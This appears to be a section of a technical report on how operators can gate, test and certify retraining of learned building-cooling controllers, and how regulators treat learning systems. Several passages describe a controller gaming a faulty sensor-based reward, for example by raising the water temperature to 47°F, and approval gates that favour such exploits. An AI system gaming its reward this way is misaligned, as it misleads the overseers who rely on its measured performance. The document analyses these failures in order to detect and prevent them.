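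The test suits a controller that works by run-time search, since the search depends on these responses. But averaging can hide a large error in one relationship. Suppose a model has an error of 0.2 on each of 30 relationships, and a new model has an error of 1.0 on one of them and 0.17 on the other 29. The new model's average error is 0.198, so it looks slightly better. An operator could avoid this by also setting a maximum error for each important relationship.

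### A lower bound on performance

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a gate that, unlike the two above, limits the probability of approving a worse policy. The user chooses a minimum acceptable performance, usually that of the current policy, and an error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a policy or "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

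The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged runs to choose a single candidate policy, then tests that candidate once on the rest. If it tested two bad policies on the same data, the chance of accepting at least one could reach 2δ.

The logged runs came from older policies, so the algorithm reweights them. It multiplies the return of each run by

(probability of the first action under the candidate / its probability under the old policy) × (the same ratio for the second action) × …

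Runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce therefore count for more. The average of these weighted returns estimates the candidate's performance, and the algorithm subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With a t-test, the candidate passes if

average − t · (standard deviation / √number of runs) ≥ minimum performance

where t depends on δ. Thomas and colleagues also used a more cautious bound that does not assume normally distributed averages, and a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. In a simulation of an underpowered car climbing out of a valley, the cautious bound allowed an improvement after 900 runs, while the bootstrap needed as few as 50. Fewer than 0.6% of policies that passed were worse than the minimum, against an allowed 5%.

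This method is poorly suited to a cooling plant. A conventional program always picks the same action in the same state, so its logs contain no information about the alternatives, and the method underestimates policies that would use them. The guarantee also assumes that the plant stays the same, and Thomas and colleagues warn that it is only approximate otherwise. Finally, the bound applies to measured reward, so if the supply-pipe sensor reads two degrees low, a policy that sends out water at 47°F can pass with high confidence.

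### Keeping to the old policy where data are scarce

The weights also become unreliable over long runs. Suppose the old policy chooses between two settings with equal probability every five minutes, and the candidate chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each decision multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04. This makes little difference over 15 minutes, but over the 288 decisions in a day the average grows to about 80,000. By a common rule of thumb, the operator would need about 80,000 logged days, or 220 years, to learn as much as from one day of running the candidate.

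Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) avoid these weights in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their method counts how often the logs contain each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the old one. Suppose that in some state the old policy runs one cooling tower 70% of the time, two towers 20% of the time and three 10% of the time. If the logs contain too few examples of three towers in that state, the new policy still runs three 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, it runs either one tower or two, whichever has the higher estimated value.

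A safety theorem supports the method, but it needs a great deal of data. To guarantee near-baseline performance without copying the old policy anywhere, the logs must contain each action in each state at least

8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)

times. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return and ζ is the tolerated loss. With 100 states, 10 actions, a tolerated loss of a tenth of V, a 5% error rate and a γ of two-thirds, that is about 575,000 examples of every pair. At one reading every five minutes, a single pair would take five and a half years.

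In practice, researchers choose a much lower threshold. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which develops a more gradual version of the method, used 10 in its experiments. The case for the method is therefore mostly experimental. Laroche and colleagues repeated their tests on 100,000 random datasets and found that it did better than competing methods, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Two of those methods used a safety test that rejected every new policy, which amounts to freezing the old one.

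*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a gate that checks the data before the policy. If the logs cover too few situations, the gate attempts no improvement. Otherwise, it approves a policy only if an upper bound on the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is small enough.

None of this would stop the slow climb from 45 to 47°F, because small variations in the setpoint produce plenty of data on water a fraction of a degree warmer. Those data correctly show a higher measured reward.

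### What shadow mode can reveal

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports simulated upgrades in which testing in isolation accounted for 60% of the detections of faulty components and shadow mode for the other 40%. Some faults appeared only under live timing.

The hotel trial found problems this way. The controller's proposals generally moved in the right direction as room temperature changed, but on fan-coil units, a type it had not trained on, they swung the valves between extremes. The fans in those units were also off in 23% of cycles, although the training data showed them as always on.

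Shadow mode cannot show what happens when a policy's actions accumulate. Suppose the old controller holds a valve at 60% and the learned one would close it. The ten-point rule limits each change relative to the last executed command, so the limited proposal is 50% every time. In control, the same policy would move the valve to 50%, then 40%, and so on until it closed. The log would also contain no data from rooms that this policy had overheated, because the old controller was still cooling them.

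The hotel's rules for leaving shadow mode look lenient. A unit qualifies after at least five hours if the predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40%. Those hours could all be overnight, so a unit could qualify without any data from a hot afternoon. A separate setting must also mark the unit as live before the software can send it commands.

### How long a live trial takes

Only a live trial can show what a new policy does to the plant, and energy use is a noisy measure. Suppose it varies by 10% from day to day, close to the 8.6% daily error of the hotel's energy baseline. To detect a 2% loss at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the operator needs

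2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (10 / 2)² ≈ 392 days

with each policy, or more than two years if the two alternate. A trial of one day each would reliably detect only a loss of about 40%. An operator therefore cannot judge nightly updates by their effect on the energy bill.

A hotel with many units can shorten the trial by running the old and new policies at the same time, which a single chiller plant cannot do. If 52 units ran the new policy while 52 ran the old one, and their energy use varied independently by 10%, the trial would take about eight days. The real trial would take longer, because the units differ and may not be independent.

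A large difference between two policies takes less data to detect. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) uses bounds that stay valid however often the operator checks them. In one experiment with a large true difference, the method identified the better policy after 657 logged samples, without running it. A live comparison took 440 samples, half from each policy, but live comparisons expose users to a policy that may be worse.

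### Approving one update after another

A gate that works well once may fail over a year of nightly use. The original paper by Thomas and colleagues stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over any number of rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ for k rounds. At δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 nights, so it no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the risk for a whole year at 5% would require a δ of about 0.014% a night and roughly three times as much data for the same power.

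Small losses that the gate allows can also add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study this problem as "bio-creep", a term from drug testing. They consider a gate that accepts an update if it improves on the current version in at least one measure and is not worse in any other by more than a set margin. If a cooling controller's gate allowed each update to make rooms 0.1°C warmer in return for lower energy use, twenty approvals could make them 2°C warmer.

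Comparing every update with the original version limits the total loss to one margin, but it lets a policy that has improved a lot lose most of that improvement. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, gradual decline was common with both simple gates. Gates that controlled the error rate across the whole series of updates reduced this decline and still approved most useful updates. Those simulations assumed unchanging conditions, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such error control fails when the data change over time, as a plant's data do.

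Qin and colleagues deliberately damaged 12 robot skills, and their gate stopped all 12. It also rejected 22.5% of undamaged candidates, which for nightly updates would mean about seven good ones a month. Stopping 12 out of 12 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 78%, and the researchers say their calibration of the gate nearly guaranteed this result.

Their rollback detector, which looked for a drop in performance after promotion, caught nine of 12 bad versions but missed all three from one training run. Rollback restores only the policy. Qin and colleagues note that the older version may no longer suit the plant. The data that produced the bad update also remain in the training set, and unless somebody removes them, the next night's training may produce the same bad policy again.

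### How a gate selects for errors

Suppose a month of nightly training yields 30 candidates that look equally promising before scoring. Their true savings have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the gate's score adds an independent error of the same size. The candidate with the best score will appear to save about 2.9 points more than the average candidate, but on average only half of that, about 1.4 points, will be real, and the rest will be scoring error.

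The operator can remove random error by scoring the winning candidate again on new data, but this won't remove error that comes from a faulty proxy. A candidate that gains by sending out water at 47°F will score well on every held-out day as long as the sensor reads low.

A gate that ranks policies by measured reward is therefore another selection loop, like population-based training in the toy experiments. A pass mark adds less selection pressure than picking the best of 30, but policies that exploit the measured reward still pass more often than those that don't. Longer held-out periods reduce random error but not the pressure towards the proxy.

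### Evidence from outside the reward

A gate can avoid this if it uses evidence that did not contribute to the reward, such as engineering knowledge. The chiller plant's unit tests and the hotel's check on valve direction compare a model or policy with what engineers expect. They would catch a network that had learned that opening a valve saves energy, but they might miss the faulty pipe sensor, because warmer water does save energy.

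Detecting that fault requires a separate thermometer. A technician who checked the water with one accurate to 0.2°F before each promotion would notice the climb once the water was a few tenths of a degree over the limit. A fixed rule could also block setpoints above 45°F whenever the chiller's thermometer and the pipe sensor disagreed by more than a degree. If the chiller's thermometer was the faulty one, that rule would waste energy until somebody checked.

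Outside evidence loses value if engineers use it repeatedly to choose among policies. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of bad policies. If engineers retrain with a new random seed after each failure and the errors are independent, there is about an even chance that a bad policy will pass within 14 attempts. The operator should therefore record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Operators can test the gate by adapting Qin and colleagues' method. They could subtract two degrees from a few weeks of logged supply temperatures, retrain the controller on the altered data and submit the retrained controller for approval. If the gate approves it, the gate would probably also approve a controller that learned the same exploit from a real sensor failure.

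Independent checks are slow, and a technician may calibrate the sensors only once a month. The operator could still allow nightly updates between checks if each new policy stays within a fixed distance of the last one that passed a full check. With a limit of five points of valve opening, a controller that moved one point a night in the same direction would have to stop updating after five nights and wait for the technician.

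## What certifiers and regulators accept

An operator can make an update gate as strict or as loose as it likes unless an outside body has to approve the result. Makers of aircraft and medical devices need such approval, but few building owners need it for an energy controller. The rules reflect what these bodies think someone can verify, so an authority that excludes controllers that learn in service may simply not know how to check one. If no rule covers a hotel's valve controller, that is usually because the law doesn't extend to it, not because a regulator has found it safe.

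### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" from "learning" AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which an FAA (2024) briefing dates to August 2024. Engineers train a learned system offline, it stays fixed in operation, and the assessment covers the exact version that will fly. A learning system keeps changing in operation, so it is "not possible to qualify each version", and the assurance has to cover the learning process.

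The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems. Those regulations require the designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. The FAA's software guidance is not adequate, because it relies on tracing each part of a program back to a requirement, which nobody can do for thousands of network weights. Freezing a network therefore removes only one of the obstacles to certifying it.

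The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic. It is concerned that they may degrade or learn something inaccurate, and suggests they may need new regulations requiring, for example, active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

Periodic retraining counts as learned AI under this scheme. A designer may record data in service, retrain offline and install a new version, but each version needs its own assurance, which limits how often the designer can update the policy. Each of Luo and colleagues' chiller trials used roughly 45 policy versions, all of which would have needed separate assurance.

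The scheme is harder to apply to a frozen network with memory, such as the hotel's first valve policy, which responds to recent rewards. In a footnote, the FAA bases the distinction on whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in the operational environment, and this policy arguably fits both descriptions.

Issue 2 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes adaptive and online learning. Even for frozen models, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning only outside the highest assurance levels, and it limited unsupervised learning to the level for functions whose failure would have minor effects.

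In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present.

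Engineers can train a policy by reinforcement learning and freeze it before take-off, so the addition of reinforcement learning does not imply that EASA would accept learning in flight. EASA did not mention learning in service in its announcement. In a conference paper that September, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask how an operator will detect and manage data drift after deployment, a question that also applies to frozen models.

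### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows for high-risk systems that keep learning. Article 15(4), on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets out the main duty for these systems. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the system's later inputs, and address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures.

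A cooling controller's outputs always influence its later inputs, so the duty depends on what "biased" means, and the Act doesn't define it. The controller that learns to send out water at 47°F because a pipe sensor reads low seems to qualify, since its own actions produce the misleading data it trains on. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) take the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements to mean resilience against disruptions to performance in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. This fault could fall outside that reading, because measured performance improves.

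The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43(4), in the copy at myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*). Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the initial assessment must have covered those changes.

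Nobody can list in advance the parameter values a controller will learn from future data, so a provider could instead describe the learning rule or set limits on the results. In the chiller plant, the climb to 47°F fits the rule "The setpoint may rise to save energy while the pipe sensor reads no more than 45°F", but it would violate the limit "The setpoint will stay between 40 and 45°F".

Article 43(4) covers changes to the system "and its performance". Limits on results seem to fit that wording better than a learning rule, which does not determine performance on its own. But the law leaves room for argument. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies applying the Act complains that the definition of substantial modification is vague, although the group's main concern is general-purpose models.

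For most critical-infrastructure systems, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. A company that wants its controller to keep learning would therefore decide whether its own list of planned changes was good enough.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them (Osborne Clarke, 2026, marks up the draft against the original Act). The final version, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

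The Act largely exempts systems already in service when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives operators a reason not to redesign old controllers. Nightly retraining probably isn't a change of design, since the learning algorithm stays the same, but replacing that algorithm with a safer one might be.

### When a controller is a safety component

Under the Act's list of uses, a cooling or process controller is high-risk only if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

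A hotel, office or university campus would normally fall outside this list, regardless of how its controller learns. District heating is on the list, but cooling supply is not mentioned.

Data centres are harder to classify because they can count as critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a fire-alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. A policy that chooses water temperatures to save energy looks quite different, but the second half of the definition could still apply because overheating the servers would damage property.

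Whether the learned policy counts as a safety component probably depends on what else protects the servers. If a separate conventional controller takes over whenever the room gets too warm, a failure of the learned policy mostly wastes energy. If the learned policy alone decides when to start the backup cooling, the case for calling it a safety component is much stronger.

A chemical plant is not on the list of uses, but its controller could be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation also sets rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". An independent body must assess any such behaviour that performs a safety function. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, which in effect permits learning within fixed limits.

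The AI Act does not apply to simulator studies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a system enters service (text from ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so an operator could not rely on it for a live trial of a high-risk controller.

### Keeping the learner out of the safety function

Industrial engineers usually rely on a separate safety function, such as a trip that shuts down a compressor when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for these functions, grades their reliability from safety integrity level 1 (lowest) to level 4 (highest). The 2010 edition of its software requirements lists AI-based fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration as "not recommended" for levels 2 to 4.

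ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, is less absolute. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can apply the existing safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the necessary assurance.
- Class III: no known methods would be enough.

A neural network that keeps learning while performing a safety function would probably belong in class III, at least until someone finds a way to verify its future versions. The report is descriptive, but the standards committees intend its three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements.

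The 2024 report also classifies AI by where engineers use it. A system outside the safety function may still affect it indirectly, for example by making the plant call on it more often. This matters for an energy optimiser. If a trip develops hidden faults at a rate λ and a technician tests it at intervals of T, its average chance of failing when needed is roughly

λT/2

Suppose a high-temperature trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and a technician tests it every year. It would fail about one in every 200 times it is needed, which is good enough for level 2. If the conventional program lets the plant reach the trip temperature once in 20 years, uncontrolled overheating would occur roughly once in 4,000 years. If a learned policy runs closer to the limit and lets the plant reach that temperature every two years, overheating would occur roughly once in 400 years, with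 no change to the trip itself.

In their 2024 joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators classify uses of AI by the consequences of failure and the AI's level of autonomy. They consider the failure probability of an AI component very hard to quantify at present. Without a credible value of λ, engineers cannot do this calculation for a learned trip, so the rest of the design has to contain the trip's failures.

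In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the computers and networks that run physical equipment. They warn of model drift and ask operators to keep people responsible and to plan for the AI's failure. They also advise against using AI such as large language models to make safety decisions. The guidance is not binding, and it does not forbid retraining a cooling optimiser every night.

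### Approval in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes before they happen. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission for each one.

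The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the specific modifications. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, evaluate the result and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The device must keep its intended use. If a modification fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the modification.

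The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make, so in principle a device could keep learning in service. Each update would still have to pass the tests in the protocol. That could work for nightly retraining, but a controller that updates every five minutes probably could not comply unless the tests were very fast.

A plan for the chiller plant might look like this:

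| Part of the plan | Possible content for the plant |
|---|---|
| Modifications | Retrain the networks nightly; keep chiller setpoints between 40 and 45°F |
| Data | Exclude hours when a chiller's thermometer and the pipe sensor disagree by more than 1°F |
| Evaluation | Pass every model unit test; stop updating if the last independent check of the water temperature is over a month old |
| Release | Install one complete version at a time and keep the last fully checked one |
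| Impact assessment | Estimate the effect of a year of accumulated updates, and of a pipe sensor that reads two degrees low |

The format transfers well because it requires the operator to write down, before training, what updates may change and what would stop them. The evidence transfers less well because a cooling policy changes the readings that follow its actions. Stored logs are therefore less useful for predicting how a new version would perform, and live trials are slow. A maker of scan-reading software, by contrast, can test each new version on stored scans against biopsy results, which the software cannot influence. A workable plan for cooling would have to rely mainly on physical limits and independent measurements, and only secondarily on energy savings.

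A device manufacturer can spread the cost of a plan over thousands of identical products, but a plan for one chiller plant may serve only that plant. A chiller manufacturer or a hotel chain would be better placed to write one.

The FDA can also refuse a weak plan. An office building's owner would need to give that power to someone else, perhaps an insurer or an independent engineer. Otherwise the people who wanted the savings could relax the plan whenever it blocked an update.

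### What the rules allow

| Rule or guidance | Learning during operation | Installing a retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Outside its scope | Covers only versions frozen before approval |
| FAA roadmap | A research topic that may need new regulations | Each version needs safety assurance |
| IEC 61508, for safety functions | Dynamic reconfiguration not recommended from level 2 upwards | Requires an impact analysis and renewed verification |
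| FDA change plan | Automatic changes that pass the plan's tests | No new submission if the change is within the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No new assessment for changes determined in advance | Needs a new assessment if the change is a substantial modification |

The rules differ partly because they cover different things. EASA and the FAA regulate equipment whose failure can kill everyone on board, while the AI Act covers uses as different as recruitment software and water supply. Europe's lawmakers wrote a general exemption for that whole range and left providers to work out the evidence, so the Act's more permissive wording does little to show that lawmakers found a way to verify a continually learning controller.

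### When the plant outgrows an approved policy

Most of these rules apply to changes in the software, not to changes in the plant around it. Suppose an assessor approves a cooling policy when the heat exchangers are clean, and five years later they are badly fouled. The policy has not changed, so under Article 3(23) there has been no substantial modification. An engineer can keep running it without a new assessment but may need one to retrain it for the fouled plant.

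Approval times make this worse. The earlier comparison of periodic retraining with continual learning assumed that engineers could install a retrained policy at once. If approval takes A days and a new version arrives every T days, each version is A days old when it enters service and A + T days old when it leaves. If the best setpoint moves by d degrees a day, the average squared error is

d² · (A² + AT + T²/3)

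If a new version is trained each month and the best setpoint moves by 0.01°F a day, a 60-day approval makes the average squared error 19 times as large as it would be with immediate installation. The typical error is still about 0.75°F, which many plants could tolerate. If the best setpoint moved by 0.1°F a day, the typical error would be about 7.5°F, and a slow approval process would defeat the purpose of retraining.

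Regulators have partly anticipated the objection. The FAA requires the developer of a learned system to consider the conditions the system will operate in throughout its life, and handles later departures from those conditions through the aircraft's continuing safety programme. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. In a plant, though, that monitoring would probably use the same ageing sensors as the controller.

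Another option is to certify the safety envelope and fallback controller instead of the learned policy. A limit on water temperature can remain appropriate even when the most efficient setpoint changes, so engineers could retrain the policy within the envelope without repeating the whole safety assessment. The envelope would still need regular checks because the thermometers it relies on also drift.

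Recurrent certification, which the FAA raised as a possibility for learning systems, would also suit frozen ones. An approval could expire after a fixed period, or as soon as an independent measurement showed that the plant had left the range of conditions the assessor considered. The operator would then have to justify either keeping the policy or changing it.
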